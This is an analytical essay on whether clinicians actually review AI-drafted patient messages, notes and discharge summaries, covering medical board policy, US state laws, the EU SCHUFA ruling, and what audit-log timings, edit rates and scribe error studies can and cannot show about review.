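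The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. In April 2024 its members adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy stating that physicians are "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and should be held accountable for any harm. The policy does not bind the boards, as JD Supra notes, but it gives physicians some idea of how a board may judge them.

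Under the policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), physicians must do more than sign AI-created records. They remain responsible for reviewing them for accuracy. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and if she can't, she may have fallen below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from the recommendation, she should document her reasons. The FSMB considers it a breach of professional duty to fail to apply human judgement to an AI output. For treatment recommendations, the policy comes close to requiring that AI only assist the physician's judgement.

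The argument for relying on responsibility is that a person who must answer for an error has a reason to look for it. This is plausible. Responsibility also gives a doctor whose licence is at risk grounds for refusing a tool she cannot check, and her hospital may listen to her.

The objection is that holding her responsible gives her a reason to check the drafts but not the time. If a proper check of each of her forty messages takes three minutes, she needs two hours before her first appointment. A stricter rule about blame will not give her those hours. Without them, she can work unpaid, stop using the drafts and fall further behind, or skim them and hope they are right. When a patient is harmed, the board will have a doctor to hold responsible, but the rule will not have prevented the harm.

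Some testimony suggests that employers do put clinicians in this position. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward at the health system Kaiser Permanente, represents colleagues under investigation for late documentation or trouble with heavy caseloads. In the Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026), she said that managers in those cases frequently recommend Abridge's scribe to save time and avoid further discipline. She also sits on a union bargaining committee, so her account gives one side of a workplace dispute. She described pressure to adopt the software, which does not establish that anyone signed notes unread. But a clinician who adopts a scribe because she is behind on her notes is likely to have little time to review its drafts carefully.

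The boards can do little about workload. They regulate physicians and have no authority over the software. The FSMB policy recommends but does not require that hospitals teach physicians about the tools, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly. The FSMB also asks developers to let boards audit their tools, so that a board can assess whether a physician who relied on an output fell below the standard of care. Audits would help after a complaint, but the FSMB describes the boards' current approach as reactive, so a doctor who skims her drafts may go years without a board noticing.

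Where doctors have enough time, the objection is much weaker, and personal responsibility probably makes them more careful. Injured patients also care that somebody has to answer for the error. But a hospital cannot cite its doctors' responsibility as evidence that they check the drafts, just as drivers' liability for accidents is not evidence that they are awake. If the hospital sets the workload, it makes sense for it to share the liability.

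### State laws that depend on human review

Three state laws attach a legal consequence to review by a person: California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), on messages to patients; California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), on insurers' decisions about medical necessity; and Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, on electronic health records.

| Law | What depends on review | Who must review | What the review consists of | Sanctions |
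|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 (California) | Whether an AI-generated message about a patient's health can go out without a disclaimer | Any licensed or certified health care provider | Reading and reviewing the message | Licensing enforcement against facilities and clinics; medical board jurisdiction over physicians |
| SB 1120 (California) | Whether an insurer may deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Administrative penalties; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
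| SB 1188 (Texas) | Whether a practitioner may use AI for diagnostic purposes | The practitioner | Reviewing all AI-created records in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards | Up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one; possible discipline after three violations |

AB 3030 requires a clinic to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a person. The clinic is exempt if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law defines neither word and does not require the clinic to keep proof. The doctor who glanced at the ibuprofen reply read it, but it is arguable whether she reviewed it. Legislators presumably meant "reviewed" to require something more than reading.

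The patient may be worse off if her doctor glances at the reply than if nobody reads it. Without any review, the reply would have opened with a notice that AI wrote it, and she might have asked a pharmacist. Because her doctor glanced at it, she sees only a message from her doctor. An earlier version of the bill handled this better. It would have required the disclaimer even after review and let clinics add that a provider had reviewed the message, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The exemption that replaced this requirement gives clinics a reason to claim review. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclaimer duty as existing law in August 2026.

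A clinic could start with the audit log to prove review under AB 3030. If the log showed that the doctor opened the medication list before sending the reply, that would be fair evidence that she checked it. If she only opened the message and sent it, the log would prove that she accessed it and perhaps read it. Correcting a clinical error would be strong evidence that she reviewed that one message. An unchanged draft would not show whether she reviewed it, since it may have needed no change.

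SB 1120 is more exacting. It took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent clinician must determine medical necessity "by reviewing and considering" the sources in the table. Because the law names the sources, an auditor can check whether the reviewer opened them. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. The doctor can then call and ask about the patient's history, and a reviewer who knows nothing about it has probably not considered it.

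Even this wording allows the software to reach a conclusion first and the clinician to adopt it, because the law requires the software to base "its determination" on the patient's history and circumstances while reserving the determination of medical necessity for a clinician. The law also forbids the software to "supplant" the clinician's decision-making, but gives no test for recognising when it has. Reporters have accused the insurer Cigna of letting doctors sign denials without opening patients' files, and those denials also had a named doctor responsible for them. State regulators can inspect the software and must examine compliance during their periodic visits to health plans, so they could find such a pattern if they asked for the logs.

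California has more detailed rules for how clinicians must review a refusal to pay for treatment than for how they must review advice on taking it. This may be because insurers save money by refusing, but bad advice about a blood thinner can do as much harm as a denied claim.

The review duty in Texas's SB 1188 became narrower as the bill progressed. The introduced version covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to check that the information was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. A later draft covered only diagnostic purposes and required review to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed", a phrase that also appears in the FSMB policy. The final law, in force since September 2025, contains no reference to accuracy or to when information is entered in the record. It refers practitioners to the Texas Medical Board's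 standards for medical records.

The Texas review duty may not cover an ambient scribe that only writes up a visit, since it is debatable whether a practitioner uses it for diagnostic purposes. Rhode Island does require review of notes drafted by AI scribes, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. Texas is stricter than California on disclosure. A practitioner in Texas who uses AI for diagnosis must tell her patients that she does, whether or not she reviewed the output.

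The first version of the Texas law would have been the easiest to enforce. An investigator could have compared a sample of signed records with their sources and counted the remaining errors. Under the final law, that comparison would still be useful evidence, but a practitioner could reply that she had followed the board's standards and still missed the error.

### When a score is already the decision

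According to the law firm Noerr's summary, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include consent and contractual necessity. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces.

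The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, limited that possibility in a case about credit, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. National Law Review reports that SCHUFA argued it made no decisions about anyone, because any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

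Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as saying that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, people would lose the protection that Article 22 was meant to give them.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to the idea of substitutive use, because the court considered how much the score influenced the outcome, not just who formally made the decision. Suppose a company sells hospitals a score that predicts which patients will benefit from seeing a specialist, and the nurses who handle referrals refuse almost everyone with a low score. By the court's reasoning, the score might count as the decision, even though a nurse signs each refusal.

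That application is an analogy, and a court might reject it. The ruling concerned loans, and the judges worried about a gap in protection that arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the customer. If a hospital runs its own software, there is no second company, and the patient would have to argue that the nurse's part was so small that the decision was still solely automated. It is also unclear how strongly someone must draw on a score before the decision counts as automated. A court would have to set the threshold somewhere between following the score in "almost all cases" and treating it as ordinary advice.

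To show that the nurses review the scores, a hospital could look for decisions that differ from them. A nurse who refers a low-scoring patient because of a symptom the software did not consider has exercised judgement. But a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence either way, since the score may usually be right. The hospital would learn most from the nurses' decisions about patients whose charts contain something important that the score left out.

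## How long does real review take?

How long doctors spend on a document before signing it can give a hospital some evidence of whether they read it. The hospital's audit log records when each event happened, such as opening a draft, scrolling, typing or signing, but not review time, which is the time a clinician spends examining an output before sign-off. An analyst has to calculate review time by subtracting one timestamp from another, and the result depends heavily on which two she picks.

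Suppose the doctor who was asked about ibuprofen opens the message at 8:00:00, clicks to use the draft at 8:00:30, changes a word at 8:00:40 and sends the reply at 8:00:50. The time she took could correctly be given as 50 seconds from opening the message, 20 seconds from choosing the draft or 10 seconds from her first keystroke, but none of these figures shows what she was looking at.

### What the clocks leave out

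Researchers have timed review in several of these ways. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. They timed each reply from when the clinician last viewed the patient's message. If a doctor read a message, checked the chart and came back to the message an hour later, the timing would start when she came back.

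*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 emergency departments in one American health system. "Active editing" time runs from when the clinician first types or places the cursor in a finished draft until she signs, excluding any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. It therefore omits time a doctor spends reading the whole draft before touching it, as well as a two-minute pause to think about a sentence.

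Without a rule about idle time, recorded review times can be too long rather than too short. If a doctor takes a ten-minute phone call with a draft open, she appears to have spent those ten minutes reviewing it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues dealt with this by discarding replies that took more than ten minutes to start or more than six minutes to write, about 4 per cent in each case. Most of those delays were probably interruptions, but eleven minutes spent going through the chart would look the same in the log.

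A hospital's log may not record every review. Clinicians in the American study could open the scribe on a phone as well as a desktop computer. If the log covers only the desktop, a draft that a doctor read on her phone between rooms will look unread.

The log also can't measure what the clinician already knows. Half a minute of attention may be enough for a physician to check a note right after the visit, because she can compare it with her memory of the conversation, but it could not be enough to check a discharge summary covering a week of other people's work.

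### The minimum reading time

Because of these gaps, it is easier to calculate the minimum time a review needs than to measure how long it took. The minimum is the number of words divided by reading speed.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long it would take to read the notes an AI scribe drafted at one Melbourne hospital. Over four weeks, the scribe drafted 248 notes containing 44,589 words. At 238 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, reading them all would take about 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds for an average note of 180 words. The researchers modelled these times and did not watch anyone read. Emergency doctors may read familiar phrases faster than the typical adult, but even at twice the speed a note would take about 23 seconds.

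The same calculation applies to a doctor with forty messages to clear before her first appointment. A set of 300 real patient portal messages used in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) averaged 69 words, and the Dutch drafts were typically about 50. Reading a message and its draft would therefore take about 30 seconds, and reading all forty pairs would take 20 minutes. A doctor who clears her inbox in five minutes hasn't read everything in it, and even 20 minutes leaves no time to open a medication list.

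For consultation notes, too, the minimum time covers only reading. In the American emergency departments, half of the recorded conversations lasted more than five minutes, so checking a note by listening to the recording would take a clinician several times as long as reading it. Few people would expect her to do that for every patient, and she relies on her memory of the conversation instead.

Suppose a hospital whose notes resemble Melbourne's finds a median of 12 seconds from opening a draft to signing it. In 12 seconds an average reader covers about 48 words, roughly a quarter of a typical note. Reading the whole note in that time would require a speed of 900 words a minute. Clinicians at this hospital signed half of the notes within 12 seconds of opening them, which is too little time to read any but the very short ones in full.

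The hospital would still not have proved that the notes went unread, because clinicians may have read them earlier, or on a phone, and opened them again only to sign. The hospital could check for earlier openings of the same drafts on any device. If it found none, the most likely remaining defence would be that clinicians looked only at the parts they considered risky, such as the medicines and the plan. This can be a sensible way to use 12 seconds, but it means that they accepted the rest of the software's text without checking it. The 12 seconds also would not prove that any of the notes contained a mistake.

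### What researchers have measured

Direct measurements of review time are uncommon, and most come from studies of workload. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* (Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe in Catalan primary care, with a review button that recorded when the clinician started and finished.

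| Source | Setting | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Kane and colleagues, citing earlier studies | Simulated consultations | Editing a draft note | Mean of 4.5 minutes |
| Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues | Catalan primary care | Start to end of the review | Mean of 15.2% of the consultation's length |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | 14 American emergency departments | Active editing, from first keystroke or click to signature | Median of 19.2 minutes with the scribe, 18.4 without |
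| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Dutch hospital, patient messages | Last view of the message to sending | Median of 153 seconds with a draft the clinician largely or partly kept, 157 from a blank page |

The simulation's figure of 4.5 minutes is six times Melbourne's minimum reading time. Clinicians in a simulation have no real patients waiting, so the figure may be closer to the time careful editing requires than to the time clinicians spend on a busy day. The time to a finished note also varied from one scribe product to another.

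In Catalonia, 15.2 per cent of a ten-minute consultation would be about a minute and a half, enough to read a note of Melbourne's length twice. But the standard deviation was 11 percentage points, so some reviews were much shorter and others much longer. The researchers also planned to compare reviewing with ordinary note-writing by timing the control group's typing from the sound of the keyboard, but they had to discard more than 80 per cent of those recordings. The paper's estimate that the scribe halved documentation time is therefore based on older studies of how long doctors spend on records, which also count tasks such as ordering tests and looking through the chart. The paper calls the estimate hypothetical.

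The American study has a stronger design because it compares notes that 164 clinicians wrote with the scribe to notes the same clinicians wrote without it. The typical difference in editing time was ten seconds, with a margin of error from a minute less to a minute and a half more, although clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each note drafted by the scribe. They therefore spent about as long revising the scribe's drafts as revising their own. The scribe may still have saved them time overall, because editing time excludes the time a clinician spends first dictating or typing her own note, which is where a scribe should save the most. The similar revision times are mildly reassuring about review, though clinicians chose which visits to use the scribe for and may have avoided the difficult ones.

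These averages can't show how often clinicians sign without reading, because the researchers excluded many of the cases where this could have happened. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues excluded any review that lasted less than ten seconds or less than 2 per cent of the consultation, so a 12-second review of any visit longer than ten minutes would not have counted. Kashiouris and colleagues excluded notes that contained text but had zero seconds of recorded editing, which is presumably what their clock would show if a clinician opened a draft and signed it without editing it.

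Reported review times can also leave out the longest reviews. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative care, two resident doctors each found that their first successful draft needed more than an hour of editing, and both gave up on it. The comparison of documentation times covers only the 17 remaining notes.

These decisions are reasonable in a study of workload, where a four-second review looks like an accidental click. A hospital that wants to know whether review takes place should start with the reviews that such studies exclude.

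### Why saving time puts pressure on review

A draft saves a clinician some writing but gives her more to read. The Dutch study timed the two separately. Clinicians who started from a blank page began their reply after 34 seconds and spent 88 seconds writing it. Those who used a draft and kept at least a tenth of its wording began after 53 seconds and wrote for 74 seconds. The total time was almost the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

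Reading a draft of the usual length takes an average reader about 13 of the extra 19 seconds before writing, which leaves six seconds for checking it against anything else. This is a rough calculation, since the two groups answered different messages and clinicians can keep checking while they write. But it suggests that clinicians spent most of the added time reading the draft and had little left for opening the chart.

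American studies of message drafts have found similarly small gains. An early pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found no change in the time clinicians spent reading, writing or replying. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median of 331 seconds for replies that started from a draft and 355 for replies from scratch. Clinicians used the draft in only 19.4 per cent of cases. If we treat those medians as averages, clinicians would lose the entire gain by spending six seconds on each draft they rejected.

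The modelled savings are larger for notes. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the Melbourne scribe saved an average typist 7.1 hours over the 248 notes, or about 103 seconds a note, after allowing for reading and corrections. The estimate for a fast typist is 71 seconds a note. The scribe's maker supplied the software and is listed as an affiliation on the paper. The model includes no time for checking the draft against the patient's record. If a doctor with average typing speed spent two minutes on that check for every note, she would take longer than if she had typed the notes herself.

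Some reports, including Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggest that fixing an AI draft can take longer than writing a reply. The study behind Dartmouth's article did not time anyone. Seegmiller and colleagues compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and estimated how much text a clinician would have to add or delete. The hospital did not allow the team's models in live messaging. The article says only that physicians "may" spend more time editing, and it leaves measuring editing time to future work.

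Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, gives a more detailed guess in the same article. His colleagues say that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change three-quarters of a draft might be quicker starting from scratch, and that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors change less than 30 per cent of the text. These are a clinician's impressions, but they are plausible and explain how the same product can save time on some messages and waste it on others.

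Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe expecting it to save two minutes a note, and gives its doctors more patients on that assumption. The doctors automatically type less, but if they still fall short of the target, they have to cut either corrections or checking. A colleague who reads the note may notice a missing correction, but can't tell from the text whether the doctor checked it. Skipping the check also does no harm that day if the draft was right. Checking is therefore the easiest thing to cut, and a doctor can cut it without deciding to.

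The same problem affects the evidence for such products. If a study measures only time, a doctor who signs her notes without reading them will appear to save the most time. O'Kane and colleagues warn that measures of time spent in notes may overstate the benefit. They also found that studies reported savings more consistently when their authors declared financial ties to the product. A claim that a scribe saves time should come with evidence about the errors left in the notes, because otherwise readers can't tell whether doctors spent less time typing or less time checking.

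Drafts can be worth having even if they save no time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft may take less mental effort, though they did not measure it. Replies that used a draft were also longer, at 54 words against 34. In the American emergency departments, clinicians finished their notes several hours earlier when they used the scribe, which helps whoever treats the patient next. A hospital can buy the software for these reasons without requiring doctors to save time. But in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians gave the need to review and edit as a reason not to use the scribe at all.

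### What a time threshold can show

A hospital can use the minimum reading time to show that a doctor didn't read a note, but not to show that she did. If the log shows that she had a 180-word note open for five seconds, and never opened it before on any device, she didn't read it. This holds however skilled she is and however well she remembers the patient, because remembering the visit doesn't tell her what the software wrote about it. Viewing times would also be relevant to accusations like the one against Cigna, that its doctors signed denials without opening patients' files, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history in less time than it takes to read a line of it.

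A time above the threshold proves much less, because a doctor who had a draft open for three minutes may have spent them on the phone or correcting the tone of the reply. A published threshold is also less useful for monitoring than a private one, since a doctor who knows that the hospital looks into anything under 45 seconds can leave the window open for 50.

Even a doctor who spends three minutes carefully reviewing a draft may focus on the wrong thing. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication. A physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. An experienced doctor might think of that question at once and type it in a few seconds. Another doctor could read the draft slowly, twice, find nothing wrong with the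 advice about diet, and send it.

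## What do edit rates show?

A doctor who changes an AI draft before signing it leaves better evidence of her involvement than one who only opened it. If a hospital saves both the draft and the final text, a computer can easily compare them for every note. The simplest measure is unedited acceptance, which means that a doctor signs an AI draft without changing its text. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, usually counted in words or characters. Dividing the number of word changes by the number of words in the note gives the share of words changed.

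These measures don't capture how an edit changes the meaning. Suppose the 50-word draft reply about ibuprofen includes the sentence "It is safe to take ibuprofen", but the drug could cause bleeding in this patient. One doctor inserts "not" before "safe", an edit distance of one word, or 2 per cent of the text. Another doctor rewrites the greeting and the closing line, changing 15 words, or 30 per cent of the text, but leaves the unsafe advice as it was.

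### Edits at UC Davis

The most detailed edit figures for an ambient scribe are in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-one physicians at UC Davis Health in California volunteered to try a scribe in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes. The scribe's vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted in each note and divided the total by the number of words in the final version.

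Physicians changed 9.0 per cent of the words in the median note and left 14.9 per cent of the notes (143 of 960) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent of words changed.

Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply the figure for only 960 notes, or 12.7 per cent of the total. Nearly all of them came from family practice and internal medicine, so the 14.9 per cent is more representative of those two specialties than of the whole pilot.

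The vendor's formula can also give a rate above 100 per cent. A doctor who cuts a 200-word draft to 80 words deletes 120 words, and dividing 120 by the 80 that remain gives 150 per cent of words changed. Another vendor might divide by the length of the draft instead and get 60 per cent for the same edit. A hospital that compares two scribes by their vendors' edit rates should first check that both vendors calculate them the same way.

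The physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own visits for errors, usually on the same day. They reported no problem, or only a negligible one, in 68 per cent. If both samples are typical of the pilot, physicians left only about 15 per cent of drafts unedited, so they edited at least 53 per cent of all drafts for some reason other than a non-negligible problem.

The ear, nose and throat specialists are the clearest case. They gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet typically changed about a third of the words in the 21 notes that had edit figures. The samples are small, and the two sets of notes may not overlap, but these doctors seem to have had firm ideas about how a note should read and to have rewritten drafts they considered accurate.

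### What clinicians change

Clinicians at another Californian hospital made few edits for style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. Eight coders sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could have more than one. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0 per cent of the passages, symptoms in 30.3 per cent, medication in 27.3 per cent and diagnoses in 25.9 per cent. Only 3.1 per cent involved empathy or politeness, and 7.2 per cent replaced everyday words with medical ones or the reverse.

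The clinicians at UC Irvine were evidently reading for clinical content, at least in these notes. The sample contains only edited notes, so it can't show how often clinicians signed a note without changing anything.

The edit rate also doesn't show how many edits corrected mistakes, because the coders recorded what each edit was about, not whether the draft had been wrong. Two of their examples are edits to clinical content, but only the first could have prevented harm. It replaces "Keppra one pump" with "Keppra 500 mg", which corrects the dose of an epilepsy drug. The second replaces "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy", which adds detail to a statement that was already true.

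Some edits make a draft worse. In a South Korean study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases, with and without a language model's drafts. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, raters gave the physicians' own notes 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, the edited drafts 4.23 and the unedited drafts 4.34. The physicians had apparently deleted some material that the raters wanted to keep. The 0.11-point difference between the edited and unedited drafts is small, and a shorter note can be more useful to the next doctor. Still, a hospital that counted every edit as an improvement would have missed this drop in completeness.

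### Drafts that clinicians don't use

Clinicians can also decline a draft altogether, and studies of patient messages mostly report how often they do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three pilots in live record systems, clinicians used 12, 17.5 and 20 per cent of the drafts. In the second pilot, use rose to 35.8 per cent at a follow-up that included nurses for the first time.

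Low use limits how often the AI can decide what a patient is told. But it is weak evidence of careful review, since a doctor who has stopped looking at the drafts also leaves them unused. It also makes the rate of unedited acceptance easy to misread. In the second pilot, clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with minimal or no changes. If that is a share of all drafts, then out of 1,000 drafts they used 175 and sent 26 with little or no change, which is about 15 per cent of the drafts they used. A hospital could truthfully report either percentage, but only the 15 per cent shows how often clinicians leave a draft almost unchanged once they have accepted it.

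Physicians used a larger share of drafts when a Stanford hospital unit piloted MedAgentBrief, software that wrote a summary of each patient's stay every night and emailed it to the physician. Over ten weeks and 384 discharges, physicians used the drafts in 57 per cent of their final discharge summaries, according to the technology publisher TechTarget. That figure doesn't measure how much of each draft they changed.

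The content of the edits matters because many of the drafts were incomplete. The medical reference service epocrates reports that missing information was the most common problem, at 25 per cent, followed by factual mistakes at 20 per cent and invented content at 2 per cent. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes, so even a close reading of the draft would not reveal them. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 and 25 per cent figures unless "errors" means only serious ones.

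### How many drafts contain errors?

A hospital can't judge whether clinicians edit too little without knowing how many drafts need correcting, but published error rates depend heavily on who looks for errors and what they count as an error.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations included recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American clinic visits and scenarios the team wrote. An AI model first searched each note for possible errors. Two models then checked the important ones against the transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third settled disagreements. By this standard, 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one error.

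Some of these errors would be hard to notice in a well-written note. A doctor told one patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

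The overall error rate of 31.3 per cent is not an estimate for any particular hospital. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates, and the rate falls to 24.8 per cent when invented identities and dates are excluded. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5 per cent in one group of scenarios to 43.4 per cent in the British recordings.

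The reviewers' instructions had an even larger effect. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the same model confirmed 79.0 per cent of a sample of possible errors, up from 9.3 per cent. Between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes counted as containing an error, depending on the standard.

Human review did not settle which standard was right. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. The strict instruction may have discarded many real errors, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians asked to check a flagged error may tend to agree with the flag.

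Other studies assess notes differently. The UC Davis physicians judged drafts from their own visits and counted an omission when a draft lacked something they would have included. In work that Fox and colleagues summarise, Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors examine individual sentences, and Bergman and colleagues applied two methods to one vendor's notes. Reddy and colleagues compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, but scored overall quality instead of counting errors.

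| Study | What counted against a draft | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Content wrongly included, left out, made up or biased | The physician who saw the patient | Omissions in 18% of notes, made-up content in 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | An important error that survived attempts to reject it | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | At least one error in 31.3% of notes |
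| Asgari and colleagues | A made-up sentence in the note, or a transcript sentence left out | 50 doctors | 1.47% of note sentences, 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Bergman and colleagues | An error under either of two methods | An automated reviewer, and clinicians without its help | 24.4% of notes by the automated method, 6.2% by the clinicians |
| Reddy and colleagues | Low scores on a note-quality scale | 30 raters who did not know who wrote each note | AI notes scored below human notes in every category |

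The sentence-level rate is far lower than the others in large part because each note contains many sentences. If 1.47 per cent of sentences are made up, and these occur at random, a 20-sentence note has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Bergman and colleagues reported that clinicians who judged notes without help found errors in about a quarter as many notes as the automated reviewer did. The automated reviewer may have flagged trivial faults. But the clinicians may have missed real ones, which makes the comparison troubling for anyone who relies on their review.

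Notes were not necessarily accurate before AI. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which raters found unsupported statements in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits. The raters' standard may be too strict, since they faulted a fifth of physicians' notes, but a fair evaluation should apply the same standard to both kinds of note.

At UC Davis, physicians judged that 5.3 per cent of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. This is probably the pilot's most useful figure for deciding how much review the notes need. But the physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true share may be higher.

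### The paediatric discharge trial

A trial in a paediatric emergency department, released as a preprint in October 2026, compared clinicians' edits with the errors in AI-drafted discharge documents. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two groups. In one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. In the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them and a clinician reviewed the drafts. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

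The main outcome was how well the family's understanding at follow-up matched the child's record. The two groups did about equally well. The difference was 0.01 in favour of the conventional documents, with a confidence interval from 0.12 in their favour to 0.10 in favour of the AI drafts.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83 per cent) before signing. The model had made 22 additions that the record did not support, and clinicians removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, but clinicians corrected only 6, leaving 16 errors in the final documents.

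Clinicians missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong expansions, but a hospital that tracked only edits would have found the results reassuring. Clinicians left 17 per cent of the drafts unchanged, close to the figure at UC Davis, and their edits included deleting false statements. They treated the drafts as assistance when correcting those statements, but mostly let the software decide the expansions.

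Yesil's explanation is that an unsupported claim stands out, while a wrong expansion of medical shorthand sounds plausible. This seems right. A clinician who has treated a child will probably be surprised to read about a fever the child never had. But if a doctor writes "BS normal" in the chart, meaning breath sounds, and the draft has "bowel sounds normal", she might expect that sentence in any discharge document. To catch the error, she has to go back to the original entry and think about what its writer was examining.

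Reviewers in this trial rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential. But the trial included only 58 AI-assisted documents, so this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent for serious discrepancies.

The trial took place at one hospital and included only 22 errors of each type. If the errors were independent, the gap between 18 corrections and 6 is too wide to put down to chance, but they may not have been independent. If the model expanded the same abbreviation wrongly in a dozen documents, and the same few doctors read them, the 16 missed errors could be one or two misunderstandings repeated many times. The exact percentages may therefore not hold elsewhere, but the trial still shows that clinicians can edit most drafts and overlook most errors of a particular kind.

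### Two teams with 1,000 drafts

An edit rate can be very misleading. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 AI drafts, 100 of which contain an error. Team A changes a draft only when it finds an error, and it fixes 90 of the 100, so its edit rate is 9%. Team B has an edit rate of 50% because it dislikes the software's style and rewrites sentences in half of its drafts, but it fixes only 20 errors while doing so.

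| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 90 | 500 |
| Unedited acceptance | 91% | 50% |
| Errors fixed | 90 | 20 |
| Errors left | 10 | 80 |

Team A's patients are much safer. Its detection rate, the share of erroneous outputs whose error the reviewer finds and corrects, is 90 per cent, against 20 per cent for Team B. However, a manager who saw only the second row would probably send Team A for training.

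Inspecting only the drafts that Team B left alone would not help much either. If the errors are spread evenly, 50 of them are in the drafts it rewrote. The team fixed 20 of those, so 30 wrong notes went out with a clinician's edits in them. A later reader might trust these more than an untouched draft, because someone had clearly worked on them.

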